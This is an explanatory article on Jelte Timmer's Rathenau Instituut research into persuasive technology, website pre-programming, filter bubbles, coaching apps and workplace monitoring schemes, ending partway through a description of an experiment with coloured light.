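# Jelte Timmer's Rathenau Instituut research on digital influence and persuasive technology

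## Jelte Timmer, the Rathenau Instituut and persuasive technology

Persuasive technology is designed explicitly to change people's attitudes or behaviour. Examples include a running app that awards badges and a dashboard display that teaches drivers to use less fuel. The researcher Jelte Timmer studied such technology between 2012 and 2018 with colleagues at the Rathenau Instituut, a publicly funded institute in The Hague that advises the Dutch parliament on science and technology. They examined websites, coaching apps and smart devices, and the conditions under which one party may use them to steer another person's choices.

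### Timmer and the institute

According to *Pre-programmed*, a lecture announcement by the Dutch engineers' association KIVI, Timmer began with social psychology at Utrecht University, moved to arts policy and management, and graduated in new media and digital culture. He then worked at Mediamatic in Amsterdam, among other places, and was there at the start of SETUP, a centre for new media in Utrecht. He joined the Rathenau Instituut's Technology Assessment department as a junior researcher. *Sincere support* (Kool, Timmer and van Est, 2015) still gave him that title, and by then his subjects also included smart mobility and big data.

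The Rathenau Instituut was founded to carry out technology assessment, the study of a technology's social, legal and ethical effects to inform public and political decisions. Starting in 1978, Gerhart Rathenau, a physicist who had directed the Philips physics laboratory in Eindhoven, chaired a commission on the social effects of microelectronics. According to the institute, the commission's most important advice was that society should prepare for the new technology, with citizens taking part in the discussion and researchers studying the consequences systematically. Heated disputes over nuclear energy and artificial reproduction made the advice more urgent. In 1986 the Minister of Education and Science founded the Netherlands Organization for Technology Assessment (NOTA), which took Rathenau's name on 2 June 1994.

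The Rathenau Instituut employs about sixty people. According to its page *Who we are*, it belongs administratively to the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences and operates independently of the national government, which provides most of its money. The ministerial decree governing it guarantees its autonomy, including in financial matters, according to the *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* from EPTA, the European network of such offices. The minister appoints board members nominated by the sitting board. The institute often criticises government policy in its reports while depending on the government for most of its budget and for its board appointments, and its main formal protections are the decree and the nomination rule.

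### The publications

Timmer's work on the subject is nearly all joint work. His most constant co-authors were Rinie van Est, a physicist and political scientist who coordinated research in the department, and Linda Kool, who studies the social effects of information technology. In order of appearance, the main works are:

- Van ’t Hof, Timmer and van Est, *Voorgeprogrammeerd* (2012) ("Pre-programmed"), a book on how websites steer choices. Timmer co-edited it and co-wrote chapters 1 and 9.
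- Kool, Timmer and van Est, *Keuzes voor de e-coach* (2013) ("Choices for the e-coach"), a preliminary study of apps that coach their users. Timmer is the second of three authors.
- Kool, Timmer and van Est, *Eerlijk advies* (2014), which appeared in English in 2015 as *Sincere support*, a book of case studies on the same apps. Timmer co-edited it and co-wrote chapters 1, 5 and 7.
- Timmer, Kool and van Est, *Ethical Challenges in Emerging Applications of Persuasive Technology* (2015), a paper for the PERSUASIVE conference. Timmer is the first author.
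- Van Est, Timmer and colleagues, *Rules for the digital human park* (2016), an essay on gene editing and persuasive technology. Timmer is the second of six authors.
- Kool, Timmer and colleagues, *Urgent Upgrade* (2017), the English edition of *Opwaarderen*, a report on public values in a digital society. Timmer is the second of four authors.
- Royakkers, Timmer, Kool and van Est, *Societal and ethical issues of digitization* (2018), an article in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*. Timmer is again the second of four authors.

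Timmer is named first on only two of the listed works, the conference paper and the opening chapter of *Sincere support*. Outside specialists wrote most of the case studies in the two books. Sixteen contributed to the 2012 book alone, on subjects from dating sites to online voting aids. Timmer's own ideas can rarely be identified, so the concepts are best credited to the group.

The subject broadened with each project. The 2012 book is about websites, and the next three publications are about apps and devices that people carry or encounter at home and at work. By 2017, persuasive technology was one of many topics, along with robotics, artificial intelligence, biometrics and virtual reality.

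In the 2016 essay that marks the turn, Van Est and colleagues borrowed two provocative words from the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk, who had spoken of "breeding" and "taming" human beings in a 1999 lecture. They compared editing the DNA of embryos to breeding, and persuasive technology to taming. Both depend on measuring people, building a profile from the data, and then intervening. Genetic engineering had received more political attention, however. Ethicists had debated it for more than four decades, and international rules on altering the human germline dated from 1997, long before the technique was practicable. Politicians had rarely treated persuasive technology as a matter for ethical debate.

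The e-coach book came with a short "message to parliament", in which Kool and colleagues summarised their findings. *Urgent Upgrade* began with a motion that Senator Gerkens and five other senators tabled on 23 September 2014. They asked the government to have the institute examine whether the country needed a committee on the ethics of digitisation, and the Ministry of the Interior passed the request on to the institute. The German Ethics Council, the World Health Organization and UNESCO had asked for the 2016 essay, according to the preface of its Dutch edition, the Rathenau Instituut's *Regels voor het digitale mensenpark*, and the institute presented it in Berlin. Parliament still requests research from the institute, whose *Science, technology and innovation in society* lists a recent study of social media and election interference that the House of Representatives Committee on Digital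 Affairs had asked for.

Industry had ties to some of this work. Philips co-financed the 2013 study, together with the technology foundation STW and a national brain research initiative, as part of a programme to develop coaching software. A Philips employee also sat on the advisory committee for the book that followed. So did Emile Aarts, a member of the institute's board and co-editor of the 2003 book that set out "ambient intelligence", the vision of smart technology hidden in everyday surroundings. Kool and colleagues stated that their 2013 study was independent and did not necessarily reflect the partners' views. The study's contents partly support this, since Kool and colleagues wanted developers to prove through randomised clinical studies that coaching apps work, which would be costly for any manufacturer.

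### Fogg's definition and his seven techniques

Timmer and his co-authors take their definition of persuasive technology from B.J. Fogg, a social psychologist who founded the Persuasive Technology Lab at Stanford University. Fogg also coined the name "captology" for the field, from "computers as persuasive technology". The word "explicitly" in the definition is important because every technology influences behaviour somehow. The 2012 book uses the broader term "pre-programming" for choices that makers build into a technology beforehand. Persuasive technology is narrower because someone must intend to change what people think or do.

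The definition does not specify who benefits, whether users know they are being persuaded, or what method is used. It covers both a budgeting program that someone buys to get out of debt and a website that coaxes visitors into a subscription they did not want. Designers draw on psychology and cognitive science. Unlike a poster or a leaflet, software can record how a person responds and adjust the next message.

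Van ’t Hof and colleagues take over Fogg's list of seven techniques, all of them familiar from daily use of computers and phones.

| Technique | How it works | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction | One button bundles several decisions | A "buy now" button that settles address, payment and delivery in one click |
| Tunnelling | A fixed series of steps leads the user down one path | An installation program in which people click "agree" five times without reading the alternatives |
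| Tailoring | Software fits information to a person's tastes or location | A phone that lists restaurants around the corner |
| Suggestion | A prompt appears at a well-chosen moment | A pop-up window that opens with "Would you like to…" |
| Self-monitoring | People track their own behaviour against a goal | A fitness schedule |
| Surveillance | Software measures and compares the behaviour of others | A firm that records how much each employee produces |
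| Conditioning | Repeated rewards teach a desired behaviour | Congratulations after a software update, or a counter of friends' approval |

Features that make a technology convenient often also influence its users. Reduction saves effort, but it also hides the options that the designer left out. Van ’t Hof and colleagues report from user tests by Fogg's laboratory that many people still welcome reduction, tunnelling, suggestion and self-monitoring, because they get more done with less work. Timing mattered a good deal, and suggestions made at the wrong moment tended to backfire. People followed a suggestion more readily when they could act on it at once, were in a good mood, or had just encountered something that clashed with their view of the world.

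Surveillance and conditioning are more coercive, and in the tests they were also harder to use successfully. People under surveillance mostly learned to look as if they were following the rules. Rewards had to come straight after the desired behaviour, but people grew lazy once the rewards became predictable, so designers needed complicated schedules to hold their attention. The 2012 book takes these results from a book Fogg published before smartphones were common, and it gives no sample sizes or effect sizes. The results are useful for recognising kinds of influence but provide little evidence of how strong each one is now.

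A message came across better when people believed it had been tailored to them, even if it had not. This raises an ethical concern because the technique then works through a false belief, and a user who learned the truth might well object.

The categories also depend on who sees the data. A step counter used for self-monitoring becomes a surveillance tool if the wearer's employer also sees the step counts, even though the software is the same.

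### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

On how far such influence may go, Timmer and colleagues point to a tension between persuasion and coercion, or even manipulation. The Eindhoven philosopher Andreas Spahn regards this tension as the fundamental ethical question about persuasive technology. The first difficulty is defining the terms, since philosophers do not all agree on where persuasion lies in relation to coercion and manipulation.

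Spahn (2012), in *And lead us (not) into persuasion*, treats persuasive technology as an act of communication that lies between manipulating people and convincing them. Convincing someone means offering reasons they can weigh and reject. Spahn draws on discourse ethics, particularly Jürgen Habermas's distinction between communicative rationality, which aims at mutual understanding, and strategic rationality, which aims at a result. An app that explains why a daily walk helps against high blood pressure is closer to convincing its user, while one that makes its user dread losing a 40-day streak is closer to manipulation, although both may lead to the same walk.

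Michael Klenk, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, instead places manipulation between rational persuasion and coercion. Rosalie Waelen, then a doctoral candidate at the University of Twente, interviewed him for the Rathenau Instituut's *AI and manipulation*, in which Timmer had no part. Coercion removes a person's freedom of choice, while manipulation perhaps reduces it a little. Klenk's "rational persuasion" resembles what Spahn calls convincing, so the two scales can be combined into one that runs from convincing through persuasion and manipulation to coercion. Much persuasive technology would then fall in the middle, because its influence doesn't rest wholly on reasons but still leaves people a choice.

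Klenk thinks an influence is manipulative when it is negligent, meaning that the manipulator wants a certain outcome and takes no care over the other person's motives. Tjerk Timan, a policy analyst at the research organisation TNO, focuses more on the person being influenced. In his account, the manipulator knows something that this person does not, and uses it to get them to do things they do not entirely agree with.

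Someone who judges influence by its consequences can approve of a prompt that gets people to eat more healthily, usually called a nudge, because it leaves them better off. Klenk rejects this reasoning because he considers negligence a failing in the manipulator even when the result is good. By his definition, two canteens could display the same salad in the same spot, and only the one whose manager never considered what customers wanted would be manipulating them. Timan further objects that, with digital nudges, good intentions do not settle whether anyone may use people's data to influence them.

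None of these tests is easy for an outsider to apply. A regulator can see where the salad is placed but not how much care the manager took, and a health benefit may take years to appear. Klenk's view explains why people can resent an influence that did them good, which a test of consequences alone cannot. To use his view, though, designers and regulators need some visible sign of care, such as telling people about the influence and asking for their agreement.

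Timmer and his co-authors define autonomy as a person's ability to choose their own goals and to decide knowingly whether, and by what methods, a technology may influence them. This does not require freedom from all influence. A man who sets up an app to nag him about smoking is exercising autonomy, and the app may help him quit, as he has wanted to for years. If his employer made the app compulsory for a goal he rejected, Timmer and his colleagues would say that persuasion had shifted towards coercion.

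Kool and colleagues observed in 2013 that influence can be more effective when people do not notice it, and openness about the methods can make a coaching app less effective. A provider who takes autonomy seriously may therefore have to accept a less effective app.

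## How websites shape choices in advance

A website influences its visitors' choices even when nobody designed it to persuade them, because its makers decide which buttons, search results and profiles appear. Such pre-programming opens some options and closes others. In their 2012 book, van ’t Hof and colleagues argue that it is unavoidable online, because the internet holds far more information than anyone can read and somebody has to filter it. A filter can save people time, but can also steer them towards a purchase or an opinion that suits the provider. Van ’t Hof and colleagues therefore regard pre-programming as neither good nor bad in itself, and are concerned with who does it, how, and for whose benefit.

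Susser and Grimaldi (2021), in *Measuring Automated Influence*, take much the same view of targeted advertising, digital nudges and recommender systems. They argue that nobody can escape influence, so critics should look at how a technology influences people and whose interests it serves. They add that a technology can do harm even when it does not change anyone's behaviour. An advertisement that sells nothing may still waste people's time, or depend on data a company gathered without their knowledge.

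### Software compared with a knife or a road

Pre-programming is much older than the internet. A knife with one sharpened edge makes its owner cut with that edge, and a road network makes some routes passable and others not. But knives and roads change slowly. A provider can rearrange a website after a single click, and after many clicks it has a profile of the user that it can use to tailor the next set of options. It can also extend a change to very large groups with relatively little effort.

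Van ’t Hof and colleagues draw another difference from Lawrence Lessig, an American legal scholar who compared program code with law. Like legislation, code allows some choices and rules out others, and it accumulates over the years as companies, users and governments press for changes. But people can break or dispute a law, while a website's users can usually choose only from the options on the screen. In 2012, for instance, Facebook had no "dislike" button, so its members could not express disapproval with a click. Such rules are very efficient because nobody has to enforce them. They also raise the moral question of whether good behaviour is still a choice when the software offers no way to behave badly.

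Lessig's point holds best for one person at one moment. Over a longer period, users sometimes negotiate with a provider. In the book's example, Facebook's members protested and the company got bad press until it gave them more settings to protect their data.

### Interface, provider and society

The book analyses online services at three levels. The micro level is the interface, where buttons, images and texts directly influence the user. The meso level covers the provider, any other parties that shape the service, and their aims. The macro level is society, including laws, culture and the long-term effects of the technology.

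A dating site that charges for messages illustrates all three. The provider needs subscribers to cover its costs, so it lets people join for free and then tries to move them to a paid account. The interface supports this aim by letting anyone fill in a profile but allowing only paying members to write to a potential date. At the level of society, the Dutch act on unfair commercial practices limits how far the provider may mislead people to sell subscriptions. The social effects may also be considerable. Statistics Netherlands found that one in ten couples who got together between 2000 and 2007 had met through the internet, although not necessarily on a dating site.

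Changes at one level also cause changes at another. Legislation leads a provider to write a user agreement, which appears on the screen as a long legal text that most people accept at once so they can carry on. If the provider has ticked the "agree" box in advance, consumer organisations may object, and their objections may eventually change the law.

Many features of a site make sense only when one knows how its provider earns money. In most of the book's cases, the money comes from advertising and market research. Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, at first wanted no advertising because they thought it favoured advertisers over users. They accepted it once the company needed investors, who expected a return. Online voting aids are an exception, since sponsors pay for them to associate their names with democratic aims. Van ’t Hof and colleagues conclude that commercial interests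 largely determine where and how sites pre-program choices.

### Twenty interviews and four types of user

To learn how people respond to pre-programming, the researchers interviewed 20 people for 45 minutes each. A recruitment agency found the participants, who knew only that the study was about internet use. Participants showed the researchers which services they used, mostly on their own accounts, and said what they thought of them. The researchers brought up the word "pre-programmed" only afterwards. They added rounds of interviews until no new types of use appeared.

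They then distinguished users by two variables: how much experience people had with the internet, and how far they left choices to the website.

| | Leaves choices to the website | Prefers to make the choices |
|---|---|---|
| **Much internet experience** | Enthusiast | Controller |
| **Little internet experience** | Follower | Rejecter |

Enthusiasts tried new services quickly and liked the convenience. One of them praised Twitter because its makers had already done the thinking and he only had to add the information. Controllers wanted to know how a service worked before they joined, and spent a lot of time changing its settings. Followers took part because it seemed the normal thing to do, and often ended up somewhere they had not intended. Rejecters were cynical or anxious about the internet, mostly because of other people's opinions.

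The number of types comes from the researchers' scheme, since crossing their two variables always produces four. The study also cannot show how common each type was, and van 't Hof and colleagues state that their sample does not represent the Dutch population. They describe the sample as random in one place and as selected for diversity in another. The types are still useful to a designer, because the same feature can please one person and annoy another. A 19-year-old soldier used Google's suggested search terms to see what other people had looked for, while a 27-year-old tax specialist complained that the suggestions took her to the wrong things.

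None of the participants, even those with long experience of the internet, knew that Google personalised its search results, and most disliked the idea once the researchers told them. One participant, a tour leader, was surprised and rather indignant that his own site about hiking in Tibet, which came top when he searched at home, did not appear on the researchers' computer. Not knowing about personalisation is a problem for autonomy as Timmer and his co-authors define it, because people cannot decide knowingly about an influence they have never heard of.

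### Five students with invented identities

Interviews reveal little about what a provider's software does out of sight, and the researchers did not expect providers to be fully open about it. From September to December 2011 they therefore worked with five students from The Hague University of Applied Sciences, whom they called the "Hague hackers". Each participant invented a person with a name, a photograph, a job and hobbies. They opened email accounts for these people and signed them up for Facebook, Twitter, dating sites and Hyves, then the largest Dutch social network. They carried out the same tasks from different computers, took screenshots of anything unusual, and compared them every two weeks. The group used this form of reverse engineering to infer how a site worked from its inputs and outputs.

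They found it hard to hide their real identities. Some erased their cookies or switched browsers, and others used Tor, a browser that hides where a connection comes from. The more they did this, the more often Gmail and Facebook asked for a phone number or other proof of identity. If an account first connected from the Netherlands and then apparently from Africa or the United States, the site locked it at once.

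The dating sites produced the most striking results. On Lexa, a free member who did nothing received five or six emails a day, three of which always announced that somebody was interested in the member's profile. Clicking to find out who it was led to a payment page. On Zoosk, sending another member a "wink" brought a written reply within seconds, but free members could read only the first line. Van ’t Hof and colleagues suspected that the sites generated these messages automatically. The regularity of the messages supports this suspicion but does not prove that the admirers were fictitious, since Lexa could have been rationing notices about real visitors. The group could not check whether there was anyone behind the messages because they had decided that contacting potential dates would be unfair to people seriously looking for a partner.

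Facebook kept suggesting that one of the invented people befriend somebody the student knew in real life. The only link the group could think of was a mobile phone number, and they never found out how Facebook had made the connection. A student also found a privacy setting for a feature that did not exist yet, with sharing already selected. Reverse engineering worked well for documenting such defaults but much less well for explaining particular suggestions. The researchers acknowledged that a few accounts over three months give only a snapshot of services that change all the time.

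### Mass personalisation and the filter bubble

The authors drew from their cases what they called the paradox of mass personalisation. To personalise information for many millions of people, a provider has to sort them all into the same kinds of categories, and a few large companies set those categories. In 2012 each person's Facebook page was unique because it showed their own friends, but Facebook arranged it under the same headings as the pages of 800 million others. A voting aid likewise gave each citizen personal advice based on the same thirty statements. It could recommend a party that matched a voter's views on all thirty but had a leader the voter strongly disliked.

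In the policy brief that accompanied the book, van ’t Hof and colleagues warned that people's freedom of expression could suffer if everyone had to describe themselves in the same terms. They also worried that users see only the choices they are offered, which is partly why they wanted people to be able to switch to other providers.

The American writer Eli Pariser had described a different danger in his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*. He argued that users see only information that fits their profile and reinforce that profile by clicking on it. Opposing ideas and more difficult material gradually disappear, and most people do not notice because they cannot see the filter. Van ’t Hof and colleagues shared his concern about hidden filtering but doubted that it mainly reinforces who people already are. They thought it confronts people with a picture companies have made of them. The picture may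 be wrong or contain something the person did not know, in which case personalisation can burst the bubble. Pariser's view implies that the remedy would be more variety. If Van ’t Hof and colleagues are right, variety alone would not be enough, because a company's description of a person would still determine what that person sees.

The students ran a small test of Pariser's claim. He had described two people who searched for "Egypt", one of whom got results about the political revolution and the other about holidays. The students entered the same search terms on different people's computers and found smaller differences, which were mostly explained by location. A search for *fietsen* (bicycles), for example, brought up Amsterdam shops in Amsterdam and Hague shops in The Hague. They also tried to alter a profile by repeatedly searching for Tibet's conflict with China and clicking on results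 about it. They hoped to push pages about hiking down the list, but the order did not change.

Van 't Hof and colleagues concluded that the filter bubble did not seem too bad for the time being, but added that the test period might have been too short or the group too similar. The tour leader's missing website supports their caution, since years of searching from home may have had an effect that a few sessions of deliberate clicking did not. The Rathenau Instituut was less careful in its *Annual report 2012*, which states that Google's search results steer people in a certain direction without their realising it. The interviews support the claim that people were unaware of personalisation, but the students' test gives little support to the claim that search results steer them.

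### Experiments on YouTube and X

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) have since tested filter bubbles on far more people, running four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants for *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They built their own video interface and manipulated its recommendations to create filter bubbles and "rabbit holes", in which one recommendation leads to a more extreme one. The effects on participants' political opinions were limited, which is fairly strong evidence against the idea that a slanted set of recommendations quickly changes minds. But participants watched for only 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, and Pariser was describing something that builds up over a long time.

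Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, studied a real platform for longer. In 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X, formerly Twitter, to seven weeks of either a chronological feed or one that X's algorithm selected and ordered. Earlier experiments with Meta had found little evidence that turning off the algorithm changed political attitudes. According to Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*, those experiments could not determine whether the algorithm had already shaped people's views before the researchers turned it off. The team therefore also studied what happened when people who had been using the chronological feed switched the algorithm on.

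Those people used X more, and their opinions shifted in a conservative direction. Gauthier and colleagues found them 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues Republicans considered important, such as inflation, immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. The researchers detected no effect on which party people identified with, and switching the algorithm off had little effect on people who had already been using it. They traced this difference between switching the algorithm on and off to the accounts people followed. The algorithm gave more prominence to conservative content and less to traditional news media. Users who saw this content began to follow conservative activists and kept following them after the algorithm was switched off.

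A pure filter bubble should push people on the left and the right further apart. On X, the average opinion moved in one direction, which fits the Dutch authors' view better, because the platform's selection mattered as well as the user's own taste. But this does not settle the dispute. An average can hide larger shifts among people who already leaned to the right, which would look more like Pariser's bubble. The new habit of following activists would also look more like his bubble, since it makes later feeds more one-sided. The experiment also covered only one platform in one country, and another company's algorithm might favour different content or have no political slant.

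Neither experiment tests mass personalisation directly, because the researchers measured people's opinions and not how companies classify them. The 2012 account is also partly out of date. At the time, Facebook users entered their education, town and relationship status, and advertisers chose from those categories. A recommender system that uses machine learning can find patterns in people's behaviour without employees defining every category by hand, but the company still sets the goal. According to Susser and Grimaldi, developers first judged recommender systems by how accurately they predicted users' ratings, and later by how well they held users' attention. The paradox therefore remains, but it now applies more to the goal than to the categories, because everyone's feed can differ while all the feeds serve the same purpose, which the users did not choose.

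### Can users reprogram a feed?

Van ’t Hof and colleagues thought users had some power over the services they used. They used the word "reprogramming" for the changes that users, regulators and others make to how a service works or how people use it. Their best example is the Twitter hashtag. Users began putting a # sign in front of important search terms, and Twitter later built the practice into its software. They connected this with the media scholars Roger Silverstone and Eric Hirsch's theory of "domestication", in which people first use a technology as its makers intended, then discover their own uses for it, and finally pass these on to others. The makers' influence is strongest in the first stage. Users can also leave a service in large numbers, as they did with the social network MySpace.

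The hashtag spread because everybody could see it, understand it and copy it. A click in a feed ranked by machine learning is much harder to use in this way, because the user cannot tell what it changes and nobody else can learn from it. The book counts even ignoring a suggestion as reprogramming, because the provider adapts the service in response. This stretches the idea too far, since a feed that adapts to a click, or to the lack of one, is doing what the provider designed it to do. It shows the user different posts but still chooses them by the same rules.

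People have some control over what YouTube recommends. According to The Brighter Side of News' *YouTube’s algorithm isn’t radicalizing people, study finds*, researchers used automated accounts to measure how long the recommendations take to "forget" a user's earlier interests. Sidebar recommendations shifted towards moderate content after about 30 videos, and homepage recommendations took longer. Few people would play that many videos just to improve their feed, though a program can do it easily.

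The book's "controllers" would look in the settings for an option to turn the algorithm off. The University of St.Gallen explains that on X, turning it off did not reverse its effect, because users still followed the accounts it had led them to. The chronological feed kept showing them posts from those accounts. To undo the influence, users would have had to go through the accounts they followed and work out which ones they would have chosen anyway.

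Users have more power when they act together, by protesting or by leaving. Van 't Hof and colleagues add that this requires people to have several providers to choose from. But by their own figures, 95 per cent of Dutch users already relied on Google for search in 2012.

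## When coaching apps and employers steer behaviour

People who install a coaching app usually want to change their habits and choose the app for its influence on them, unlike most people who visit a search engine or a dating site. Kool and colleagues use the word "e-coach" for an app or device that measures a person's behaviour, analyses the data and gives feedback meant to change that behaviour. The case studies in their 2015 book cover health, money, energy use, social behaviour and stress at work.

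Self-measurement is much older than the smartphone. In the opening chapter, Timmer, Kool and van Est cite the Italian physician Santorio Santorio, who weighed himself before and after every meal for thirty years, and Frederick Taylor, who brought precise measurement into the workplace in the early twentieth century to make work more efficient. A human coach sees a client only during sessions and otherwise depends on what the client reports, whereas an e-coach can record behaviour as it happens and respond at once, for instance when a dieter is about to eat at McDonald's. Once a company has written the software, another copy costs almost nothing, so the app also reaches people who would never have hired a coach.

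### From arm movements to health advice

A step counter illustrates the loop of measuring, analysing and giving feedback. Its sensor records movement, which software converts into steps and then calories. The app compares the step total with a norm, such as 10,000 a day, and shows the wearer how many remain. It may also suggest a short walk. If the wearer takes one, the sensor records the extra steps and the display changes.

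Each conversion can introduce errors. Kool and colleagues point out that a wristband may count lively gestures as steps and miss steps taken while the wearer's hand rests on a supermarket trolley. Trackers worn on the hip have trouble with dancing. Manufacturers also tune the devices to an average walking speed, so the devices undercount the steps of slow walkers, including obese people and women in the last weeks of pregnancy. Slow walkers include some of the people who most need encouragement.

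Fitbit's maker replied that the trend over time matters more than precision. This is reasonable for someone comparing this week's walking with last week's. It is less reasonable when the app compares a person with a fixed norm, and even less so when an insurer pays out only above a certain score.

### Moods, diets and money

Stress is harder to measure than steps because physical activity can change the same bodily signals and stress shows itself differently from person to person. Van Lieshout, Wiezer and de Korte of TNO, who wrote the chapter on work stress in Kool and colleagues' book, found that only a combination of methods, such as body sensors and questionnaires, measures stress reliably. Apps for social behaviour have similar difficulty measuring moods. Time Out!, which is meant to stop domestic quarrels from escalating, relies on users' answers to a few questions about how they feel,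 and researchers dispute whether such questions identify a mood correctly.

Developers mostly try to automate measurement. But Harro Maas, who wrote the chapter on money, thinks that recording expenses by hand may create the awareness people need in order to spend less.

Accurate data can still lead to poor advice. Sander Voerman, who studied health coaches, found no scientific consensus on what makes a diet healthy. A diet app has to choose one view, and its users rarely learn which one or why. The Wattson, a home energy meter, glows blue when a household uses less than the average the owner has entered and red when it uses more. Niels Compen, Jaap Ham and Andreas Spahn point out that people may respond by spreading their consumption over the day without reducing it. Mistakes are more dangerous in medicine. Kool and colleagues cite a 2013 test of four apps for identifying skin cancer, some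 of which classed melanomas as benign.

E-coaches help some people. According to studies that Kool and colleagues cite, people with activity trackers exercise more, and some jog on the spot before bed to reach their target. But few researchers had measured how long such effects last, and a 2012 survey by the consultancy PwC found that half the owners of fitness wristbands stopped using them after a while.

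Many coaching apps are free or very cheap, so their providers need another source of income. Mint, a budgeting service, distinguished between its "users", who managed their money on the site, and its "clients", businesses that paid to reach those users. The Dutch budgeting site Yunoo earned part of its income from fees for recommending products. A paid recommendation may be the best one, but the user cannot tell. Maas saw the same problem in price comparison websites. When the Dutch financial regulator examined their transparency and objectivity in 2012, only one site passed.

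The evidence on data sales is weaker, because Kool and colleagues could not establish how much personal data companies were selling. Several providers denied selling individual users' data, although their privacy terms allowed it. Data could also leak without being sold. In 2011, some Fitbit users' sexual activity appeared in Google search results because their profiles were public by default.

### When somebody else chooses the technology

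The user of a free app at least decides whether to install it. In their 2015 conference paper, Timmer and colleagues consider what happens when an employer, an insurer or a government has a say in that decision. Their argument has five steps:

1. Persuasion respects a person's autonomy if that person knows about it and freely chooses its goals and methods.
2. A person who decides alone can meet this condition by giving informed consent.
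3. Employers and insurers increasingly promote or require persuasive technology. They may then set the goal, and employees or customers may find it hard to refuse.
4. Designers can also build persuasion into lamps, televisions and other household devices, where people may not notice it and so cannot judge whether they agree to it.
5. Anyone who assesses a persuasive technology must therefore also consider who provides it and what that party wants.

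The case studies suggest that the second step is too generous. Someone who downloads a budgeting app at home has no employer watching, but still cannot give informed consent without knowing that companies pay for the app's recommendations. Employers and insurers make this problem worse by putting pressure on people who already lack that information.

Timmer and colleagues support the third step with two workplace examples. The oil company BP offered its staff Fitbit trackers, and points towards cheaper health insurance if they walked a million steps. According to Nield (*In corporate wellness programs, wearables take a step forward*, 2014), BP stood to gain from a more productive workforce while health insurance costs were rising, and employees gained from regular exercise.

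In trucks fitted with Daimler's Fleetboard system, a GPS transmitter sends data by satellite to a server, where a fleet manager can see each driver's route, stops, braking and fuel consumption. Feedback on driving style is supposed to cut fuel use by up to 10 per cent. The manager can use the same data to check on breaks and downtime.

Timmer and colleagues classify such cases by whether the user and the provider agree on the goal and whether use is voluntary. They left the cells of their table empty and argued only that persuasion becomes ethically problematic towards the bottom right, so they did not decide where the two examples here are placed.

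| | Agreement on the goal | No agreement on the goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary** | BP's step challenge, for an employee who wants to get fitter | BP's step challenge, for an employee who joins only for the discount |
| **Mandatory** | Fleetboard, for a driver who also wants to save fuel | Fleetboard, for a driver who objects when the manager uses it to check breaks |

Fleetboard belongs in the bottom row because Kool and colleagues describe an employer that made all its drivers use it. Even a driver who wants to save fuel loses some autonomy this way, and Timmer and colleagues would allow that only if the benefits justified it. Each example appears twice because people in the same scheme can have different aims, so an employer cannot place a scheme in the table without asking the people who have to use it.

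### Discounts and pressure from colleagues

BP's challenge was voluntary in that nobody had to join. The technology critic Evgeny Morozov, whom Timmer and colleagues cite, doubts that this is enough. People on a tight budget may need the cheaper insurance so badly that they have no real choice.

The sums could be large. Bloomberg's *Wear this so HR knows you're losing weight* (2014) describes Cory Slagle, a school administrator whose wife worked for BP and who could cut $1,200 from his annual insurance bill. He walked more than a million steps, changed his diet and lost 70 pounds (32 kilograms), and he was delighted. A person can welcome the result of an offer that would have been very hard to refuse, so his case does not refute Morozov. It also shows that an employer's influence can extend to an employee's family. The tracker was only one way of earning points, however, so a person could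 turn it down without necessarily losing the discount.

If an employer or insurer raises the ordinary price to pay for discounts, people who refuse are worse off than before. An employer might argue that a discount harms nobody, because those who refuse pay what they would have paid anyway, but that holds only while the ordinary price stays the same.

Insurers have used similar incentives. Kool and colleagues describe the Dutch car insurer Fairzekering, which monitored driving through a device under the dashboard. Fairzekering returned 35 per cent of the premium to drivers with a green score, 10 per cent to those with an orange score and nothing to those with a red one. The British insurer PruHealth awarded 10 points for a day's sport, up to 40 a week, and required 800 points a year before it paid anything back. Both schemes count as voluntary, but they put much more pressure on customers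 who are short of money.

Pressure can also come from colleagues. The San Francisco start-up Buffer gave all new employees a fitness wristband and let them decide what data to share. But its "chief happiness officer" told Nield that applicants who disliked the idea might not fit into the company's culture. The software company Autodesk offered trackers as an optional extra, and somewhat more than half its American staff accepted at first. Many others evidently declined, so employees there seem to have been free to refuse.

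Timmer and colleagues accept that group pressure, unspoken norms and the employer's greater power all limit free choice. They want employers to avoid mandatory persuasion or at least to approach it cautiously, after open discussion of everyone's interests. They do not provide a way to tell when a voluntary scheme has become mandatory in practice. One could first ask what people lose if they refuse, and whether they can get the same benefit in another way.

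### New uses and disputed methods

A driver may accept Fleetboard to save fuel and later learn that the manager also uses it to check breaks. Timmer and colleagues call it function creep when a system introduced for one purpose is later used for another. The driver might never have agreed to the second use. The driver has moved from the table's left column to the right without making a new decision.

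"Function creep" may be too mild a term for Fleetboard, because Compen, Ham and Spahn note that Daimler itself advertised the data as a way to compare drivers and adjust their pay. The manufacturer had therefore planned this use from the start, and it was function creep only to drivers who had heard about nothing but fuel. Drawing on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, the three authors want data to stay within the context in which a company collected it. A manager could then share fuel data to improve the feedback but could not use it for discipline.

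People can also agree on the goal but object to the method. Compen, Ham and Spahn imagine a version of Fleetboard that exaggerates how much pollution a driver causes. Even a driver who wants to pollute less would have good reason to feel deceived. The table covers only goals and voluntariness, so it would need a third dimension, for methods, to include this objection. Timmer and colleagues do include methods in their conclusion, where they call for agreement on "goals, methods and interests".

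### Influence through light

Ambient persuasion works through a person's surroundings. Timmer and colleagues imagine a system that measures sleep with a wristband, suggests a bedtime on the television and turns the lamps to a colour that makes people drowsy. The user may never consciously notice the change in colour, and so would have no chance to agree or object to it.

They cite *Making it not too obvious* (Maan, Merkus and colleagues, 2010), an experiment on coloured light in which 57 people, all but one of them students, set the heating in a simulated house. Over ten tasks, participants had to keep the rooms comfortable while using as little energy as possible. Half saw their consumption in watts, next to a high and a low reference value. The other half saw a lamp colour the wall behind the desk, from green for low consumption to red for high.

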